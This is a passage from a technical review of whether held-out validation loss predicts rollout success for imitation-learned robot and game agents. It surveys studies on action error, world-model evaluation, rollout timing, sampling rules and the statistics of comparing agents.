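Four SmolVLA policies learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. In ten rollouts each, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. The policies' action errors on the held-out recordings differed by only about 1%. Across all dataset sizes, the differences in success between SmolVLA seeds were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.04), so the seeds probably differed in ability in a way that the action error didn't reflect.

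The test is much weaker for ACT, whose seeds differed in success rate by no more than chance could explain. There may have been no real differences for the error to predict, and ten rollouts are too few to detect modest ones. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 rollouts of each policy. The results don't rule out a useful link between error and success among ACT seeds.

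### Policies of different types

Policy types with lower error tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

This comparison has two weaknesses. It ranks only five entries, counting trimmed and untrimmed Diffusion Policy separately, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Diffusion Policy also has an advantage over ACT because its error covers only the next 24 steps, while ACT's covers the next 100.

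SmolVLA and π0.5 are easier to compare because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Unequal horizons can't explain this mismatch between error and success rate.

### Arms that never moved

Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest pose. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Over the whole study, the arm never moved in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's. It always moved under ACT and π0.5.

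The tendency behind this failure can even lower the loss on held-out recordings. An untrimmed recording begins with idle frames, where the correct action is to stay still. A policy that has learned to stay still whenever the arm is at rest gets all of these frames right, and its error is large only around the moment when the person starts to move. The cars that never pulled away from a stop had the same inertia problem.

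Cowling tested this explanation by removing the idle frames. Four Diffusion Policy models trained on untrimmed recordings succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts (5%). Their counterparts, trained with the same seeds and numbers of demonstrations but without the idle frames, succeeded in 34 of 70 (49%). Yet the models trained without idle frames had slightly higher errors on their own validation recordings. The two validation sets contain different frames, so a small difference in error means little, but the errors gave no sign of such a large improvement in success rate.

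Lighting also contributed. The recordings took place at about 500 lux and the rollouts at 117 to 394 lux. In a separate test under brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, while the same checkpoints started in 2 of 50 in the dimmer light. So part of the failure was a response to the change in light, which held-out recordings made in the original light couldn't have revealed either.

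In rollouts where SmolVLA's arm moved, its error was a much better guide to success, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Error was only weakly related to how often the arm started (−0.18). Cowling concludes that held-out error predicts performance well when the policy doesn't fail to start. That may overstate the result, because the study doesn't compare the −0.81 with the correlation that the number of demonstrations alone would give. ACT always started, but its error still predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

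Cowling proposes testing for this failure offline by showing a policy the opening frames of held-out recordings, with the arm at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. It is not yet known whether the result would match how often the arm really starts. A game developer could try the same test on the first frames of a level, since game recordings can also begin with idle moments, such as a countdown or a player looking over the controls.

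### A rising loss with improving actions

Cowling also scored ten checkpoints from each of 70 training runs of ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. For ACT, held-out loss and action error both fell slightly and then levelled off. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every dataset size and then climbed, while action error fell.

| Policy | Held-out loss at the end, relative to the first checkpoint | Change in action error, 200 demonstrations |
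|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 3.5 to 5.1 times | −29% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 2.8 to 5.3 times | −18% |
| SmolVLA | 2.0 to 2.9 times | −12% |

The reason is that these losses, as noted earlier, don't measure the error of the finished action. In flow matching, which SmolVLA uses, the network's input during training is a mixture of a demonstrated action a and random noise z:

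x = (1 − s)a + sz

Here s is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network receives x and has to predict the direction a − z. After long training on a small set of recordings, the network pulls every input firmly towards an action it has seen before. Suppose that on a held-out frame it heads for a remembered action â instead of the correct a. Its error in the predicted direction is then

(â − a)/s

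If â and a differ by 0.2, the squared error is 0.04 when the input is pure noise (s = 1), 0.16 when it is half noise and 4 when it is one tenth noise. In the last case, the input contains most of the correct action. A network that estimated the action by dividing the input by 0.9 would have an average squared error of only about 1.2 if the noise has a variance of 1. So a network that relies on its memory can have a high loss at low noise levels even though the action it finally produces is only 0.2 off.

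An earlier checkpoint can instead make better use of lightly corrupted inputs, which lowers its loss, but produce worse actions when it starts from pure noise, as it must on the robot. Diffusion Policy predicts the noise instead of the direction, but its loss similarly magnifies errors at low noise levels.

Early stopping on held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so the effect on rollout success is unknown. Simulation results from Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that the drop in success can be severe, although their policies used a different loss.

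A game agent that generates camera movement by flow matching, such as the one in *TaskFrame*, could show the same pattern. A rise in its held-out camera loss would not by itself justify stopping training.

### How far the results carry

Cowling's study covers one task, one arm and one laboratory. The rollouts took place in dimmer light than the recordings, so the success rates partly measure how well each policy handles that change. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so the results that pool many rollouts, such as the effect of trimming and the share of arms that never started, are much more reliable than any comparison of two checkpoints. Only final checkpoints were run on the robot, so the study can't show which checkpoint within a run was best, and the evidence on that choice comes from simulation.

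A second study on a real robot found a similar result. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable and plug it into a socket with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials. Among 21 insertion policies of one type, the correlation between lowest validation loss and success rate was +0.08. With so few policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to +0.49, so lower loss could still be moderately associated with higher success. Each policy's validation loss was also measured on recordings from its own dataset, and differences between those datasets could have hidden a relationship.

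Abbas and colleagues' loss curves resemble Cowling's. Loss on held-out recordings reached its minimum early, then stayed flat for ACT, rose by 12% to 26% for the diffusion policies and more than doubled for flow matching. They always used the final checkpoint, long past the minimum. Of the trials in which they had picked up the plug, some of these policies inserted it in all of them, while the flow-matching policy did so in 36%. The curves had different scales, but their shapes didn't separate the good policies from the poor one.

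The strongest reason to expect better results in games is that Foster and colleagues found a close link between validation loss and reward when they used log loss, which most game agents use to predict key presses. But their models were copying another network, not a person. Cowling's design would also be easier to repeat in a game, where a program can restart the level and count successes, so each checkpoint could get hundreds of rollouts instead of ten.

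### What validation loss is still good for

Validation loss is still most clearly useful for finding mistakes. A run with a broken data file, the wrong list of recordings or a faulty training recipe usually stands out because its loss is far from that of similar runs. LeRobot's example script for calculating loss on held-out recordings, in a copy kept by D-Robotics, recommends the technique for debugging and for checking whether a policy is learning. However, its comments advise against judging how well a policy performs by this loss, particularly if the policy learned by imitation.

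Held-out error can also help a researcher decide whether to collect more demonstrations or train for longer. With 12 demonstrations, training for ten times as many iterations lowered action error by at most 4% for any type of policy, while increasing the number of demonstrations to 200 lowered it by 31% or more. With 200 demonstrations, longer training did help Diffusion Policy, whose error was still falling when training stopped. These figures describe what the policy has learned from its data and don't depend on how well it acts.

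Training loss can't be used to choose between checkpoints, random seeds or models. A policy trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly, so in Cowling's study the policies with the lowest loss on their training recordings had the lowest success rates. Ranking the datasets by training loss would have put the smallest one first. For ACT, the rank correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

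Cowling also recommends using action error, but not the loss of diffusion and flow-matching policies, to decide when to stop training. The evidence for this use is weaker. In Barannikov's experiment, ACT kept improving after its validation loss, which is itself an action error, had almost stopped changing. In Kim and colleagues' simulated tasks, the squared error of the actions on held-out demonstrations never identified the best checkpoint, and its rank correlation with success was −0.22, worse than the loss's. A plateau in action error therefore shows that the policy has stopped getting better at predicting the recordings, but it isn't a safe reason to discard later checkpoints.

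## Do other offline measures predict play better?

Researchers have tried to improve on validation loss by changing the recordings, the error measure or the choice of moments to score. Cowling found that a robot policy's action error predicted success only as well as the number of demonstrations did. A better measure should therefore predict success among policies trained on the same data, but few studies have tested this directly.

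### Steering errors and driving success

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 policies to steer a simulated car. The policies differed in training data (0.2 to 80 hours), cameras, network depth, loss function and protection against overfitting. The researchers tested them at up to 11 points in training, with 25 trips per test, and compared the share of successful trips with several measures of steering error. The table gives the strength of each correlation in a town and weather that were new to the policies.

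| Error measure | Validation recordings | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera, normal driving | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera, normal driving | 0.65 |
| Relative error above a threshold | Front camera, normal driving | 0.64 |

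The side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees when it is heading off the road. For the disturbed recordings, a program briefly pushed the steering off course and the expert corrected it. Both kinds of recording contain situations like those a policy's own mistakes create, which is probably why they were more informative.

The last measure counts the frames in which the error is at least a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. With a fraction of 10%, an error of 0.01 counts if the expert's angle is 0.05 but not if it is 0.5. Small errors therefore count mainly on nearly straight roads.

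These correlations mix policies trained on very different amounts of data. For each measure, the researchers also dropped the half of the policies that scored worse on it, so the rows don't all describe the same policies.

A second test comes closer to the choice a developer faces. Codevilla and colleagues varied six settings, one at a time, in two towns and checked whether the policy with the lowest error was also the best driver. Relative error identified the best driver in 10 of the 12 cases, and squared error in 6. In the eight cases where the competing policies had learned from the same recordings, relative error identified the best driver in seven and squared error in four, which is about as many as guessing would. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the best policy sometimes beat the next best by a single trip.

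### Scoring only the critical moments

When a robot carries a bottle across a table, many paths will do, but the gripper has to close in the right place. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, therefore count only the errors in short intervals that decide whether the task succeeds:

1. An AI agent that can interpret images looks through each held-out video, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around possible boundaries.
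2. It marks moments when the robot is about to touch an object, align something with a target or do something visibly risky. If the demonstrator tried the same step several times, it keeps only the last attempt.
3. A program averages the policy's overlapping predictions for the same moment, as the robot does in use.
4. It compares these predictions with the demonstration and takes the median error over all the marked frames.

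The error for one frame is

e = min_P (1/|P|) Σ ‖â_p − a_q‖²

Here â_p is the predicted action at step p, a_q is the demonstrated action at step q, and P is a way of pairing the two sequences in order. The program uses the pairing with the lowest error. In simulation, paired steps could be at most one step apart, so a policy that acted one step early received only a small penalty.

The researchers tested 27 policies in simulation, with 240 trials each. Critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Restricting the ordinary error to the critical intervals, without the other changes, gave −0.78. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded in 10.8% of trials, while the one with the lowest critical-interval error succeeded in 53.3%, the highest rate of any policy tested.

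Part of this advantage disappears when the policies share the same training data. Four of the 27 policies learned from only 20% to 80% of the recordings, and ordinary error ranked all four too highly. The other 23 appear to share the full training set. For those 23, the correlations recalculated from the published results are −0.76 for ordinary error and −0.88 for the critical intervals. The new measure is still better, but the gap is about half as large as across all 27.

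These 23 policies differ in design, size or length of training, and their success rates range from 3% to 53%. The study doesn't test policies that differ only in seed, which would be harder to rank. On real robots, each comparison involved just four policies trained on different amounts of data. For two of the four tasks, different people recorded the training and validation demonstrations, and the results were less consistent. In one of these tests, policies with higher errors tended to do better.

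A version for games could mark the moments when a player opens a door, aims at an enemy or chooses a route. But Huang and colleagues consider the method less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory, which would include finishing a Quake level. The method could also miss an agent that never starts, because the marking rules exclude idle moments and ordinary movement.

### Learning from failed runs

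All the measures so far penalise a policy for doing something sensible that the demonstrator didn't do. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate computer interfaces, gives an example with three possible actions, two of which work. One policy assigns a probability of 0.2 to the demonstrated action and 0.7 to the other working action, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Another assigns them 0.4 and 0.1, so it matches the demonstrator twice as often but succeeds only 50% of the time.

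Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, use recordings of both successful and failed runs. Their method applies to agents with a Q-function, which estimates how likely each possible action is to lead to eventual success. If a run succeeded, none of its actions can have made success impossible. If a run failed, any of its actions might have been the fatal one, but nobody knows which. A good Q-function should therefore rate actions from successful runs higher than actions in general. One of the two scores the researchers propose is

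SoftOPC = mean Q in successful runs − mean Q in all runs

A Q-function that gives every state-action pair a value of 0.7 scores zero, while one that averages 0.8 in successful runs and 0.6 overall scores 0.2. The other score, OPC, counts how many values exceed a threshold instead of averaging them.

The reasoning resembles the earlier bounds on cloning, but only fatal mistakes count, meaning actions that make success impossible. In a task of T steps with no randomness, the chance of success is at least 1 − Tε, where ε is the average probability of a fatal mistake in situations the agent reaches without having already made one. The recordings also contain other situations, so the scores only approximate ε.

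In a version of Pong that ended after one point, SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the success of 175 checkpoints, while the agents' training loss had a correlation of −0.18. On a real robot, SoftOPC's correlation was 0.94 across 15 grasping policies, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%.

The method also did well among 452 policies saved while training on a single set of 100,000 simulated grasping attempts, with rank correlations of 0.86 for OPC and 0.76 for SoftOPC. But the policies came from different stages of training, so any measure that changes steadily during training might do well. An older measure based on Q-functions reached 0.81 in this test but only 0.50 on the real robot.

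The main obstacle for game agents is that a cloned policy has no Q-function. It produces action probabilities, and Irpan and colleagues did not test whether those could be used instead.

### Playing inside a learned world model

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies in a world model, a network that generates the images likely to follow from the current ones and an action. Each test starts with the first image of a held-out episode. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those, until the task ends. A person or another AI model then judges whether the policy succeeded. Training the world model requires recordings of actions and their results, but the test needs no simulator or robot. Unlike in ordinary offline scoring, the policy's mistakes can affect what it sees next. Across seven world models, *GigaWorld-1*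 found that following the policy's actions accurately over long runs mattered more than producing realistic images.

*RoboScape* (2025) compared checkpoints trained on the same data. It trained one policy on 200 recordings of a lifting task, saved it every 250 epochs and ran each checkpoint 100 times in both a simulator and its own world model. The success rates in the simulator and the world model had a correlation of 0.953, while those from two other world models correlated much less with the simulator's. But this was a single task, and the checkpoints came from every stage of training, so the result doesn't show whether the world model could separate checkpoints of similar ability.

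Other studies compare policies that differ more widely. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their world model preserved the ranking of policies, although it was poor at generating realistic contact with objects. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across policies that differed in design, data and task. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six general-purpose robot policies. In that study, however, the world model received only the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. The policies did not respond to the generated images, so the result doesn't show how well the model would replace a real run.

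Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results in *WorldFailBench*. They compared five policies on each of 20 simulated tasks, calculated the correlation within each task and averaged these, so differences in task difficulty couldn't inflate the result. The average correlations for seven world models ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. Repeating the runs in the original simulator gave 0.94, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the poor agreement.

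The world models were also bad at predicting the effects of small changes. One policy succeeded in every simulator run with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and in none with it turned to −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate at −80 degrees. In 95% of all such comparisons, the models understated the change in success rate.

A common error in world models is showing a success that wouldn't have happened. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline world model showed robots completing grasps that had failed in the simulator. Further training to make the model follow actions more closely reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Reducing computation can also change the ranking of policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models misranked two robot policies when the researchers cut image generation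 to two steps.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists correct game mechanics and persistent state as requirements separate from image quality, and notes that a blocked path mustn't look passable. If it did, an agent that gets stuck against walls in Quake might walk through them in a world model's version of the game. Testing in the real game avoids this risk, so a world model is mainly useful when developers can't run the game automatically or often enough.

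### Checks a game developer can build

None of these studies looks separately at policies that differ only in seed, so none shows that its measure would have worked where Cowling's action error failed. Simpler checks can reveal particular faults, although the evidence linking them to play is limited.

| Check | Fault it could reveal | Tested against play? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each type of action | Rare actions the agent never chooses | Only for related scores, with mixed results |
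| Accuracy when the action changes | Copying the previous action | Proposed only |
| First move from rest | An agent that never starts | Proposed only |
| Error on states the agent reached, with expert labels | Poor recovery from its own mistakes | Indirectly, with side cameras and disturbed driving |

Measuring accuracy separately for each type of action can reveal large differences that overall accuracy hides. Codevilla and colleagues scored existing models on real driving videos. The weakest and strongest models were almost equally accurate on straight sections (90.0% and 90.4%) but differed greatly on turns (32.4% and 50.7%). They couldn't run these models on the road, so they don't know whether accuracy on turns predicted how well the models would drive.

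For keys and buttons, the F1 score mentioned earlier gives no credit for moments when nobody presses anything:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false presses + missed presses)

Even so, a higher F1 score for held keys didn't lead to more progress in Malyshau's Quake tests. Calculating F1 separately for each key would at least show whether a model that predicts frequent keys well was failing on rare ones.

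**Accuracy when the action changes.** In the earlier example of a key that changes state in 5% of frames, the policy that copies the last action is right in 95% of frames, and the policy that uses the image is right in 90%. But over 1,000 frames, the copier predicts none of the 50 changes. If the image policy's errors are spread evenly, it predicts 45 of them, along with 95 that didn't happen. Its F1 score for changes is 0.47 and the copier's is zero, so this measure ranks the image policy higher. Counting a predicted change as correct if it falls within a frame or two of the real one would avoid penalising harmless delays.

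Kieto logged two related measures for the simulated car. One was the delay between the expert's first turn and the policy's. The other was the error between each prediction and the expert's action one to three frames later. A fall in this error would suggest that the policy was anticipating. Kieto didn't compare either measure with driving success. A developer could also check whether predictions match the previous action better than the current one, which would probably mean that the policy is copying. Yue and colleagues' causality score also addresses copying, but they compared only four model sizes trained on the full data, too few to show that the score predicts play.

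**First move from rest.** Cowling's proposed test should suit games with a still opening scene. The screen hardly changes until the agent moves, so a recorded opening frame is close to what the agent will keep seeing. If an agent makes ten decisions a second and has a 2% chance of pressing a movement key at each one, the chance that it stands still for five seconds is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The images must be processed exactly as in live play, and if the agent takes its past actions as input, those must show no keys pressed.

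**Error on states the agent reached.** A developer can save moments from rollouts, ask an expert what to do in each, as DAgger does, and measure the agent's error against those answers. When comparing several agents, pooling moments from all of them would prevent the set from reflecting only one agent's mistakes. The 2018 driving study offers only indirect evidence for this measure, because its side-camera and disturbed recordings imitated such mistakes and didn't come from the policies being compared. Labelling is also expensive, and a new agent may reach situations that the set doesn't contain.

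When many measures are tried on the same few agents, some may seem to predict play by chance. Abbas and colleagues calculated 67 offline measures for their robot policies. If 67 unrelated measures had no predictive value, about three would still pass a 5% significance test, so a promising measure needs a second test on new agents. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a search through 108 statistics for agents that plan with a learned world model. In 17 training runs, the paper found no sign in the recorded data of which agents would later collapse in closed-loop use, and it recommends a small number of closed-loop tests instead.

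## How should play in the environment be measured?

A rollout score depends on the test settings as well as the policy. An agent with the same weights, and so the same validation loss, can play well or badly depending on where the game starts, how long it lasts, how fast it runs and how the program turns the policy's probabilities into actions. Researchers need to fix these settings before comparing agents and report them with the score.

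### Starts, time limits and seeds

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 180 tasks in six types of game. Each task fixes the game version, the stage or random seed, the difficulty, the available actions and the length of play. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, also makes the program wait until the game reports that it is ready, so that loading screens and menus don't count as play.

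*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a robot benchmark, had no standard time limits, so the operators decided when to stop each rollout. It also drew the starting positions separately for each policy. A policy could benefit from easier starts or a more patient operator. A game developer can avoid both problems by loading the same saved starting positions for every agent and stopping each rollout after the same length of time.

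The random seeds for rollouts, which decide things like where monsters appear, are separate from the training seeds. Different rollout seeds don't always produce different games. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, ran a scripted player on 200 seeds in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. They got only 103 distinct games, because 98 of the seeds led to the same one, so they counted each distinct game once.

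### The game clock

Shin and colleagues also measured how much running the game in real time changes the results. They trained a small network, the clone, to imitate the scripted player. The game advances one tick every 28.6 milliseconds, and the clone typically decides in about 2 milliseconds. A common shortcut pauses the game while the agent decides, then advances it by the number of whole ticks the decision took, which here is usually zero. The clone hit 98.6% of its shots under that rule, but the same clone hit 83.8% when the same games ran in real time.

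In real time, the game sometimes moved on before a new decision arrived, and the old action continued. To separate the effect of this delay from the effect of worse decisions, Shin and colleagues made the teacher wait for the clone's server before each of its own decisions. In one set of games, the teacher hit 95.5% of its shots without the wait and 86.8% with it, while the clone hit 80.0%. Delay lowered the teacher's hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and the remaining 6.8-point gap came from the clone's decisions and its simplified input. On a second computer, which skipped fewer than 0.1% of ticks, the effect of delay disappeared, but the clone's hit rate was still 5.6 points below the waiting teacher's.

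A real-time score therefore depends on the computer as well as the policy. Running several games at once can also change the timing, so Shin and colleagues ran their Doom tests one at a time. In the MineRL competition, Kanervisto and colleagues found that Minecraft agents scored much lower on the researchers' own computers than on the organisers' servers, but they couldn't identify why.

Pausing the game during each decision, as Malyshau did in Quake, is a reasonable way to measure the quality of decisions, but it can reverse the ranking of agents. Pan and colleagues compared the language model GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that took about half a second. With pauses, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. Without pauses, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale, while Jev averaged 13.51. *AutoPILOT* (2026) also tests agents on the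 same games with and without pauses, and uses the drop in performance to measure the effect of slow responses.

How well an agent plays also depends on how often it chooses an action. Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, cloned about two hours of human play in a Doom arena where monsters approach from all sides. The recordings contain one action every four ticks. The model killed 178 monsters in ten episodes when it chose actions at that rate, but only 10 when it chose one every 20 ticks. In a corridor scene, however, Shin and colleagues' clone earned more reward when it held each action for four extra ticks.

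### The likeliest action or a sample

In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how the rule for choosing actions affects scores in Atari games. Their agents choose actions with a small network cloned from expert play, and some also receive written advice from a slower model. The table compares average scores over 12 episodes when the agent always takes its most likely action and when it samples from its action probabilities, with the same weights in both cases.

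| Game | Clone alone, likeliest | Clone alone, sampled | With advice, likeliest | With advice, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 107 | 135 | 18 | 162 |
| Seaquest | 42 | 63 | 63 | 143 |
| Q*bert | 25 | 108 | 125 | 177 |
| River Raid | 1,032 | 867 | 337 | 649 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 0 | 475 | 25 |

In Space Invaders, advice seems very harmful under one rule and slightly helpful under the other. In RoadRunner, sampling eliminates most of the score. The sampled averages are noisy. In another batch of 12 episodes, the Q*bert clone without advice averaged 67 instead of 108. The unsampled scores can vary too little. With advice, the Q*bert agent scored exactly 125 in all 12 episodes, apparently because it repeated the same game, so the extra episodes added almost no information.

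A parameter called temperature, τ, gives a range of options between the two rules. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and with a temperature near zero the program almost always selects the most likely action.

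Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained chess models only to predict human moves. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was 0.001. The researchers explain this as a majority vote: if players make different mistakes in a position, the most common move is often better than a typical player's move. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, so a low temperature doesn't always make a model better than the players in its data.

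Neither rule for choosing actions is right for every agent. Li and Shi recommend selecting each agent's rule on one set of seeds and measuring the agent's score on another. When every agent took its most likely action, one way of delivering advice seemed to beat the other in four of seven games. When each agent used the rule selected for it, the same way of delivering advice clearly won in only two.

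### How many rollouts are enough?

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of n rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Rollouts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 50 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

Comparing two agents takes more rollouts, because both measurements contain error. To detect a difference between true success rates p₁ and p₂ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each agent needs about

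n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts. For 50% and 60%, that is 385 each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for differences smaller than 10 points, but with 100 each, an experiment would detect the difference between 50% and 60% only about three times in ten.

Using the same starts for both agents can reduce the number of runs needed, because some starts are easy for both and others hard for both. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and their results differ on only 20% of starts, about 155 matched pairs are enough to detect the difference. If their results on a given start are unrelated, pairing saves nothing. Smaller differences still require many pairs. *PhAIL* (2026) estimates 600 to 1,500 for a difference of five points.

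Researchers should also choose the number of rollouts in advance. If they check for a significant difference after each fifth of the rollouts and stop as soon as they find one, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test that allows early stopping without raising this risk and needs up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier methods.

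When a score isn't just success or failure, the error in its average depends on how much the score varies between episodes. In Golchinfar and colleagues' test, a model averaged 17.8 kills over ten Doom episodes. *Training a Tiny Doom Defender*, by the developer of a rival clone, reports that the same weights averaged 20.38 over 1,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 5.35. An average of ten episodes therefore has a standard error of about 1.7, so the original result was 1.5 standard errors too low, which could easily be bad luck. The rival clone averaged 22.19 kills on the same 1,000 seeds, a lead of 1.8 kills rather than the 4.4 implied by the published figure.

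### Why training seeds need a separate count

A thousand rollouts of one policy measure that policy precisely, but they contain no information about how much the result would change if someone trained it again. If a researcher trains S policies with different seeds and runs each for E episodes, the standard error of the average is

√(a²/S + b²/(S × E))

where a is the standard deviation of true ability between seeds and b is the standard deviation between episodes of the same policy.

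Suppose the success rate is around 50% and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 1,000 rollouts of a single policy, the standard error is about 10 points. With 200 rollouts of each of five policies, it is 4.7 points, and with 100 rollouts of each of ten, 3.5. Someone who treated all 1,000 rollouts as independent would calculate 1.6 points in every case.

One training seed is enough to judge whether a particular finished agent is good enough to release, but showing that one training method is better than another takes several. In their benchmark of 12 games, Kanervisto and colleagues repeated the Atari and Doom training with three seeds and averaged the scores of the last three checkpoints in each run. Averaging across checkpoints also made the results less sensitive to when training stopped.

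### What to score

| Score | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | Many games already provide it | A few large rewards can dominate it |
| Progress checked by the game engine | Gives credit for partial success | Someone must define the stages |
| Win rate | Easy to interpret | Depends on the opponents |
| Elo | Puts many agents on one scale | Has no meaning outside the group compared |
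| Scripted tasks | Test chosen abilities cheaply | Cover only the abilities someone thought of |
| Blinded human ratings | Can cover open-ended instructions | Slow and expensive |

Measuring progress is useful when agents rarely finish, as in Quake, where finish rate can't distinguish between agents that all score zero. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that progress scores distinguish between robot policies in fewer trials than success rates do, and recommends reporting both. Success rate is still needed because an agent can make steady progress without ever reaching the end.

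Human raters shouldn't know which agent they are watching, and should see the agents in random order. A finer rating scale doesn't always give more detailed results. In ArmnetBench, operators could mark a success as poor in quality, but they did so in only 3.5% of rollouts. In DeepMind's Playroom, scores on scripted probe tasks matched human raters' judgments of which agents were better, so tests that take less effort to run can sometimes replace raters during training.

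Elo is a rating system from chess. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, adapted it for games with one player. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in Starpilot and in Craftax, a survival game. They then:

1. ran every agent on the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game;
2. compared each pair of agents version by version, counting the higher score as a win and a tie as half a win;
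3. fitted one rating per agent to the resulting win rates, with random play at zero.

An agent rated D points above another has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it, so an agent with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

The researchers fitted a line relating the best rating to the logarithm of training compute, and extended it to ten times more compute. It predicted a rating of 1,152 in Starpilot, where the best agents reached 1,111, and 2,043 in Craftax, where they reached 2,088. Each error is equivalent to about 6 percentage points of win rate. At 100 times more compute, the errors were about 11 percentage points. Similar lines for the average game score extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax the line didn't fit even the smaller runs.

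Average score and Elo can rank agents differently, as an invented example shows. Agent A scores 100 on one level and 1 on nine others, while agent B scores 2 on all ten. A has the higher average, 10.9 against 2, but B wins nine comparisons out of ten. Because Elo ignores the size of each win, it changes more smoothly as agents improve, but it also doesn't show whether B is any good. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has no direct connection to the task. They did not study cloned agents, so it is unknown whether validation loss would predict Elo better than it predicts game score.

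### How rollout scores mislead

An agent may have memorised the levels, as the clone in the Procgen game Heist seems to have done. Evaluators can check for this by setting some levels aside before recording any demonstrations, and reporting scores on familiar and new levels separately.

A few lucky episodes can also distort an average. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial for the software library imitation, compares clones of a stronger and a weaker player at balancing a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes each, the stronger player's clone averaged 127.6 and the weaker player's clone averaged 98.6. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the 20 scores into two groups and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one, showed no significant difference. One of the weaker player's clone's episodes scored 253, more than twice its next best. Its median was only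 86, compared with 128 for the other clone. Deleting the outlying episode would be dishonest, so the remedy is to run more episodes and publish all the scores, or at least the median and the spread.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the levels used for the final report inflates the result, even if nobody trained on those levels. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the best of Mandlekar and colleagues' 40 checkpoints, so the chosen checkpoint will on average score lower on new levels.

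Pan and colleagues avoided this by choosing instructions on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. They had a slower model write playing instructions for Jev and kept those that raised Jev's score on the validation tasks. The first round of instructions raised the average score by 10.9 points on the validation tasks but by only 5.8 on the test tasks. In an obstacle game called Temple, the gains were 43 points on validation and 14 on test. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain part of the drop, but reporting the validation gain would have nearly doubled the apparent improvement.

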